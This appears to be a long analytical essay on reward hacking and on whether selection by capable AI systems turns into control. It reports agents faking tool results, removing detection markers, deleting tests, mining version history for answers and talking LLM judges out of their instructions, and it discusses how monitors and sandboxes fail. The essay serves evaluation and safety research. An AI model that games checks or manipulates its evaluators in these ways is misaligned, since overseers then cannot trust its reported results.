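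The lab reports that new exploits appear after every patch and are often harder to detect. One of its defences works without knowledge of the exploit, by rejecting speeds that the hardware cannot reach. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and the graphics processor in the lab's example can perform at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that does the full calculation needs at least about 0.14 milliseconds. A fake whose reported speed is only twice that of the standard method could still pass.

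The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, searches over AI agents that write code (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own program, and scores the result on programming tasks. In the main experiment, the search raised the share of tasks solved on a standard test from 20 to 50 per cent.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers searched for agents that would stop faking their work. The language model behind the agents sometimes wrote results for tests it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that an agent then took its own fake log as evidence that its changes worked. To detect faked tool use, the researchers had the agent's program insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool it had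 not used. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitation, and up to 2 if the model also used tools every time.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 without tampering and another had scored a perfect 2.0. The second agent came from only two modifications. One of them removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect. The researchers found the removal because the system records every change.

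This case is hard to place in either category. The checking code stayed the same, and the researchers had hidden it from the agent, but the check got its information from markers in code that the agent could edit. Rescoring a different agent would have given the same result as before, because each agent has its own copy of the markers. However, the agent's descendants would inherit the change, and a search that favours high scorers would tend to produce more of them.

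Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve, which mostly exploited flaws in verifiers without altering them. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, but a program can check only a finite number of points. A search can then find a function that is positive at every checked point and negative in between.

They avoided a similar problem in a search for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The standard geometry software was too slow and accumulated errors, so they divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. They estimate the volume of their best solid at 1.84, but the strict method guarantees only 1.81, since counting only what can be proven usually gives an underestimate.

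Evaluations of AI agents have the same problem. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes agents that earn full marks by deleting failing tests or replacing parts of the verifier as it runs, both of which alter the scorer. Other agents search a project's version history for the answer without altering anything. The paper cites a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks. If each run had that chance independently, and cheating always got the top score, picking the best of four runs would select a cheating run 77 per cent of the time. According to the paper, people usually respond by removing the submission that cheated and patching that verifier, but the same kinds of exploit then appear in other tasks.

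In nearly all these cases, somebody noticed because the results looked too good. A program that cheated to get a modest improvement would have attracted less attention, so the documented cases probably over-represent obvious exploits.

### Evaluators that read

A person who scores texts has a state too, made up of what they believe, what they expect and how tired they are. Reading a draft can change all of these, and nobody can restore the reader to their earlier state. If an early draft convinces a reader that short answers are evasive, they will give later short answers lower marks.

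Recent evidence suggests that the effect could be large. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This shows that text can change what a reader goes on to do. It does not show how easily a careful evaluator would be persuaded, because the participants were targets of persuasion rather than judges told to look for errors.

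Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to earn human approval, then gave people a limited time to judge whether the models' answers were right. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, even though the models had not become better at the tasks. Best-of-n with the same judges would favour the same sort of answer. Such answers may exploit a weakness the reader already had, such as trusting a confident explanation when there is no time to check it, without changing the reader's standards.

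Language models that act as judges can also be swayed by text in the answers they judge. Unlike a person, a model with fixed weights can start every judgement from the same blank conversation, so earlier answers do not affect later judgements and their order does not matter. But a candidate's text still helps determine the verdict on that candidate, and if the model compares several candidates in one conversation, one can influence how it reads the others.

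In two of AlphaEvolve's experiments, language models were part of the scoring. In one, a guessing game, a program earned 1,000 points for identifying a hidden mathematical function and lost 10 points for each question it put to a model that knew the function. The researchers had told the model never to reveal the function. Soon the best programs were those that tricked the model into revealing it fastest.

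The researchers then allowed the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes". Like the low-bandwidth oracle's short list, this restricts the possible answers, but here the restriction limits how much information the evaluator can leak. The leak stopped, but the answers were often wrong, especially for complicated functions. Testing one program took hundreds of calls to the model, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap one. The resulting program beat the versions that could not query the model, but it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

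In the other experiment, the program had to question guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules, with a cheap language model playing each guard. Three doors hid prizes of 0, 100 and 110 dollars, so opening one at random would earn 70 dollars on average. AlphaEvolve quickly found questions that guarantee the 110-dollar prize if the guards follow their rules. These questions earned only 83 dollars on average because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised the average to 94 dollars.

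The language model revising the program then proposed attacking the guards' instructions instead of the puzzle. Further revisions raised the average score to the full 110. A flawless solution would also earn 110, so no one could tell from the score that the program was now winning by talking the guards out of their roles. Georgiev and colleagues could see the change because they read the questions and the accompanying notes.

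### Keeping the evaluator fixed

One remedy is to return the evaluator to s₀ every time by running each candidate on a fresh machine or in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a machine that the system wipes after each run. In the three-program example, A would then win in all six orders. If a run takes 100 seconds and preparing a clean environment takes 20, the search takes a fifth longer. A faster option is to rescore a known program after every tenth run, which adds about 10 per cent to the search time. If that program's score shows that the state has changed, the search has to repeat the runs since the last good check.

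Running each candidate on a fresh machine does not stop it from tampering with its own score. If the researchers with the deleted files had rerun each perfect-scoring program separately, the one that deleted the files would have deleted them again and kept its perfect score, while the others would have lost theirs. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits, but the agent that removed the markers did not need to leave its sandbox to do so. Containment can also fail, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although those agents were acting in the world and not being selected as candidates.

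Isolation creates a further difficulty, because candidates are scored in a different environment from the one where they will be used. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, tried to stop his simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

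Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. The organisms evolved to use their advantage only some of the time, so one that used it half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. He succeeded by tracking replication along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because he could watch the organisms in their normal environment and remove them there, which is not possible for a program whose first real use could do the harm.

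Write-protecting the scorer takes less effort and deals directly with deleted files and altered tests. It restores the condition g(x, s) = s for everything it protects. But the protection has to cover everything the score depends on, including the sensors. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent but left the markers within its reach. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and stop the rest.

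The line of agents that led to the honest score of 1.67 in their experiment began by improving how the program recorded its use of tools, the same part of the program that the cheating agent tampered with. Protecting the markers by forbidding edits to that part would have blocked the cheat, but also an early step towards the best honest solution. Write protection also does nothing against a program that only reads, such as one that finds the correct answer in leftover memory.

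Hiding the tests makes it harder for a program, or the model that writes it, to target their weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checking functions, though they give no figures, and one agent still got round the hidden check. Hiding the tests also gives honest candidates less to learn from. The tests become less secret as the search goes on, because each decision to keep a candidate carries some information about them. Choosing the best of 1,024 programs by their hidden scores can reveal up to 10 bits about the tests, and a long search makes many such choices. Drawing new random tests each time slows the leak but makes scores harder to compare.

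The most thorough protection is to score a program from its code without running it, since a program that never runs cannot change anything. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a partial version for a benchmark in which models try to speed up existing software. The benchmark still runs each submission, but GPT-5 then reads the ones that pass to look for tampering with the tests, and a majority vote over several readings decides. The vote helps against random mistakes, but less against misleading code that is likely to fool every reading in the same way. Using a model to read the code also brings back the problem of evaluators that text can influence. And for many programs, the only way to learn the result is to run them.

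Formal proof avoids some of these problems because a proof checker is a simple program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, however persuasive the argument sounds. Georgiev and colleagues used one for some of AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Running a program that builds such sets can test only a limited number of sizes, but a proof can cover infinitely many. In three dimensions, one AI system proved a formula for the size of the sets, and another translated the proof into a form the checker could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult to translate, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

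## Whether the distinction disappears as systems become more capable

A cap on the number of samples, a sandbox and a human reader can all help to keep selection harmless, but each relies on limits to what the system can do. Some people expect those limits to disappear as systems improve, until selection and control amount to the same thing. The argument for this collapse makes five claims:

1. More capable generators propose candidates with larger effects.
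2. They also exploit their evaluators more often, so choosing among a fixed number of candidates protects people less.
3. Better scorers predict what releasing a candidate would cause, so choosing by score becomes choosing by consequences.
4. People let capable systems carry out their own choices and stop reviewing them.
5. A system that chooses by consequences and carries out its own choices is a controller.

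Together they imply that selection by a capable enough system is control.

The claim about controllers is conceptual, because anything that picks actions for their results and then carries them out is by definition controlling events. How large the effects are, how often models exploit evaluators and whether people stop reviewing are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between systems. The claim about scorers is partly conceptual and partly empirical. A scorer that ranks candidates by their predicted consequences is choosing by consequences, whatever its designers call it, but whether scorers start doing this as they improve is an empirical question.

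Better generators can propose candidates with larger effects. For example, a model that writes only broken programs can't propose one that rewrites its own tests. But a choice does not become steering just because its effect is large, any more than a forecast does when it starts a bank run.

### Two ways of analysing one system

Demski ends *Selection vs Control* by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system. Analysing it from the inside means looking for a set of options, a way of trying them and a way of scoring them. Analysing it from the outside means asking how well the one output it actually produces does in the world. Someone who trains a neural network usually thinks about training from the inside, as a search through possible weights, but takes the outside view when asking how the finished network will perform on cases that were not in its training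 data.

If Demski is right, a system doesn't turn from a selector into a controller by becoming more capable. Even a program that picks the best of 16 replies has only one chance to send a particular customer a good one, so people could always have analysed it as a controller. Capability changes how much they miss by not doing so. If the program only answers questions about opening hours, analysing how it selects replies covers nearly everything that matters. If it proposes how to acquire a valley for a reservoir, the analysis also has to cover what would happen in the valley.

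Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. This doesn't show that the distinction between selection and control disappears, because that would require powerful searches to be controllers, not just powerful controllers to contain searches. A powerful search doesn't control anything by itself, just as a powerful engine on a test bench doesn't go anywhere. Building a controller around a search may be easy, which is why so much of the argument depends on people letting the system carry out the options it selects.

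Better models of the world can make a process more like selection in one respect and more like intervention in another. Demski treats the resources needed to evaluate an option as a scale. If evaluation needs more resources than the process could ever have, the process has to commit to one option without testing any, which is pure control. If evaluation needs none, the process can check every option and return the best. An engineer with an accurate simulator can test a thousand bridge designs on a computer instead of building one untested, so in this respect capability makes a process more like selection. But if the simulator also covered the people who use the bridge, the search could favour designs for their effects on those people.

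Control doesn't require search either. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals without any apparent representation of a target. He warns that such a system could be severely misaligned without planning anything. Checking a system for internal search would therefore miss some controllers.

### Whether strength or feedback decides

Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from strong search, whatever form the searcher takes. If he is right, the distinction between selecting and intervening never offered much protection, and greater capability only makes that obvious. But some strong searches, such as looking through a billion proofs for the shortest valid one, don't steer anyone.

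Defenders of non-agentic predictors say that a system can foresee an effect of its output without the output having been selected for that effect. A doctor may know that a diagnosis will make a patient stop smoking without having chosen the diagnosis for that reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that aiming leaves a statistical trace, because a system with an aim will reliably reach outcomes that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. To find such an outcome, an optimiser needs a signal that it is getting closer.

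A lock with ten dials of ten positions each has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, 100 tries are always enough to open it. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove the kind of feedback the clicks provide by never rewarding a predictor for what its released answers cause.

If training a predictor on fixed data keeps it from getting feedback on the effects of its answers, its capability matters much less, because it can't learn those effects by trial and error. A predictor with a detailed model of the world might still calculate them without feedback. But knowing the effects of its answers wouldn't give it a reason to choose answers for those effects, and defenders of this approach claim that training on fixed data doesn't give it one either.

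If training accidentally gave a system an aim, it could be hard to notice. A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is getting a model to report what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues require their system to state the claims behind a prediction in ordinary language, so that auditors can read them. They argue that a hidden aim would either appear in those statements or cause errors that training penalises. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may contain information that never appears in its statements.

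The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not test a finished one. The closest evidence on feedback comes from ordinary language models, because developers have trained some of them much more heavily on results than others.

### Exploit rates do not simply rise

The steepest increase appears in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Scale AI researchers of 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a benchmark task. The researchers confirmed a violation only if the record showed a concrete way of cheating, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link to the grade. Many violations involved finding the official solution in a project's version history.

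On SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks require changes to real software projects, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues warn against attributing either change to the models themselves. Some agents may have had access to the version history or the internet when others did not, and the audit did not correct for these differences. The audit also counts only passed tasks, so a task drops out if a model stops cheating on it and then fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. But this explains only a small part of the fall, because the cheating rate on the 36 tasks that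 both models passed still dropped from 67 to 11 per cent. Whatever the cause, newer models do not always cheat more.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by changing tests to contradict the written task and telling agents to follow the task, so that any pass was a cheat. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating rates depended at least as much on the task as on the model. With one altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software repairs but only 2.9 per cent of the short programming problems.

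*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. Agents could see tests of separate features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests. Part of the weaker models' larger gap between the two scores may just be worse programming, because the gap includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. In either case, someone selecting by the visible score would overrate the weaker models' work.

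Very weak models may be unable to exploit much. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an exploit rate of 8 per cent and learned little about what its evaluator would accept. Substantial exploitation appeared only in models that could predict the evaluator's verdicts. This supports a threshold below which exploits are rare, but it does not show that rates keep rising with capability above it.

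In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models as agents on data-processing and programming work where shortcuts were available but unnecessary. The three models that solved the fewest tasks all had exploit rates below 1 per cent, and so did the one that solved the most. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts would include an exploit at the model's measured rate. If the scorer always preferred exploits, this would also be the chance of selecting one.

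| Model | Tasks solved | Attempts with an exploit | At least one exploit in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 87% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 9% |

The zero for Opus 4.5 is an estimate. The sample cannot rule out a rate of 1.3 per cent, which would put the last column at 19 per cent. Even so, o3 solved almost the same share of tasks as Opus 4.5 and exploited far more often.

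The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining data. V3 then learned mainly from examples, whereas R1-Zero learned by reinforcement, which rewarded it for results. Drawing 17 attempts from V3 keeps the chance of an exploit below 10 per cent, but with R1-Zero a single attempt puts it above 10 per cent. So a fixed limit on attempts can stop protecting against exploits without much change in the underlying model.

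This is the best evidence here that feedback matters more than capability, but it comes from only one pair of models, which differ in more than reinforcement. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive and does not infer any general effect of scale from exploit rates across models, because benchmarks differ in how they define exploits and in the opportunities they offer for them.

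All 13 models Thaman tested exploited more often on harder versions of the tasks, including Opus 4.5, which went from zero to 1.2 per cent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant trend over time across developers and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they could not rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks than their benchmark contains. People tend to give the most capable models the hardest work, so exploitation in actual use, which none of these benchmarks measures, could rise even while it falls on every fixed set of tasks.

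### What METR's figures measure

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

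| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the tests' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and excluding cheats removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent program. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can influence cheating rates.

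These results show that a capable agent may exploit its tests often enough to make its abilities hard to measure. They bear only indirectly on selection, because during the tests Sol could run a command, look at the result and choose the next command accordingly, which is control. Some of its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests, which it could use before its final submission. A model that writes 16 complete answers and never learns how any of them scored can't use feedback in this way.

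The figures matter for selection if somebody runs such an agent many times and keeps the highest-scoring result. Its cheating rate is then part of the base rate, and any undetected cheat counts as a success. Choosing between models by their benchmark scores is also a form of selection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by METR's strict count, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Somebody who accepted every pass would have rated Sol about 24 times higher.

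METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. This is a reason for caution about the later result of zero for GPT-6 Astra, though copying a solution from a version history would be fairly hard to hide because it usually leaves a command in the log.

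### Isolating the evaluator

Experiments with isolation weaken the claim that better generators exploit their evaluators more often. Thaman varied intermediate outputs, protected the files that determined the grade and restricted access to other files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. At those rates, the chance of at least one exploit in 16 independent attempts would fall from 66 to 12 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance also got worse. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but did not stop other tricks, such as writing special cases for particular tests.

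Imperfect obstacles can still help. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a word-guessing game with the solution in a file on the machine. The rate of cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two models always cheated when the file was in plain view and never cheated at any harder level.

Closing every route is harder. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that the command an earlier agent had used to find the answer no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, the agent read the protected material from another copy on the machine. After the researchers removed that copy, no new attempt reached the material, and one agent solved the task honestly. Repeating the known exploit would not have revealed the second route. The researchers tried this kind of repair on only three tasks, so it is uncertain how well it would work across a whole benchmark.

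Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, blocked the network, removed future versions of the software and made the environment read-only. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest of the 20 tasks, and some searched the whole file system. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. The explanation fits the DeepSeek comparison, but the experiment did not vary the training. The isolation made these attempts fail but did not stop models from trying, and a more capable agent might find a gap that these models missed.

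Isolation does not correct a scorer that misjudges good work, nor does it affect what happens when somebody uses the selected output.

### Cutting outcome feedback

Without feedback from released outputs, many scorers can improve without choosing by score becoming choosing by consequences. A scorer can get better at checking whether a proof is valid or a program sorts a list correctly without predicting how readers will react, and its scores would be the same if they reacted differently.

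The claim can still hold for a scorer trained on customers' later behaviour, which could drift towards charming them as the letting agent might. Training can also make a generator attend more to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models before and after training that taught them to exploit rewards. It measures how much a model's behaviour shifts towards what it believes the grader prefers when the user prefers something else. That shift grew from 29 to 83 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5. Both increases support the view that feedback matters, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

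The collapse argument also assumes that scorers improve along with generators. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of good answers and answers designed to fool them. The models scored the good answer higher between 68 and 84 per cent of the time, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick. Scale alone doesn't seem to make a scorer hard to fool, so a stronger generator may still be paired with a weak scorer.

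Cutting feedback is not enough to prevent steering when a system scores options by forecasting their consequences, as in a search over plans. Feedback can determine whether a predictor has been shaped to steer, but a program that selects options using that predictor's forecasts can steer either way, and more accurate forecasts help it steer better.

### Keeping review

If people review what the system selects and can reject it, a search over plans can affect the world only through their decisions. More capable systems make that review harder because they produce more to read. Zhao and colleagues describe coding agents that produce more than any developer can meaningfully review, which leaves automated tests as the only check.

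Those tests become less informative as projects grow. Among the most severe cases, the gap between visible and hidden test results widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap for the largest programs was 100 points, meaning the software passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Giving agents more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap.

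Automatic reviewers have a similar weakness. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, language models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on larger software repairs. If cheating is common, a monitor that misses half of it is adequate only when something else has already lowered the rate of cheating.

Instructions are an unreliable substitute. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57 per cent of the final solutions as exploiting them. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and one model exploited the shortcuts more often with the prompt. Zhong and colleagues got a much larger effect on short problems by telling agents to stop and explain when a test contradicted the task, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent under looser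 wording to 1 per cent.

They also gave agents a way to end a task and ask for a person. On software repairs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a fairly small reduction in ordinary performance. The option was much less effective with Claude Opus 4.1, and it depends on the agent choosing to ask.
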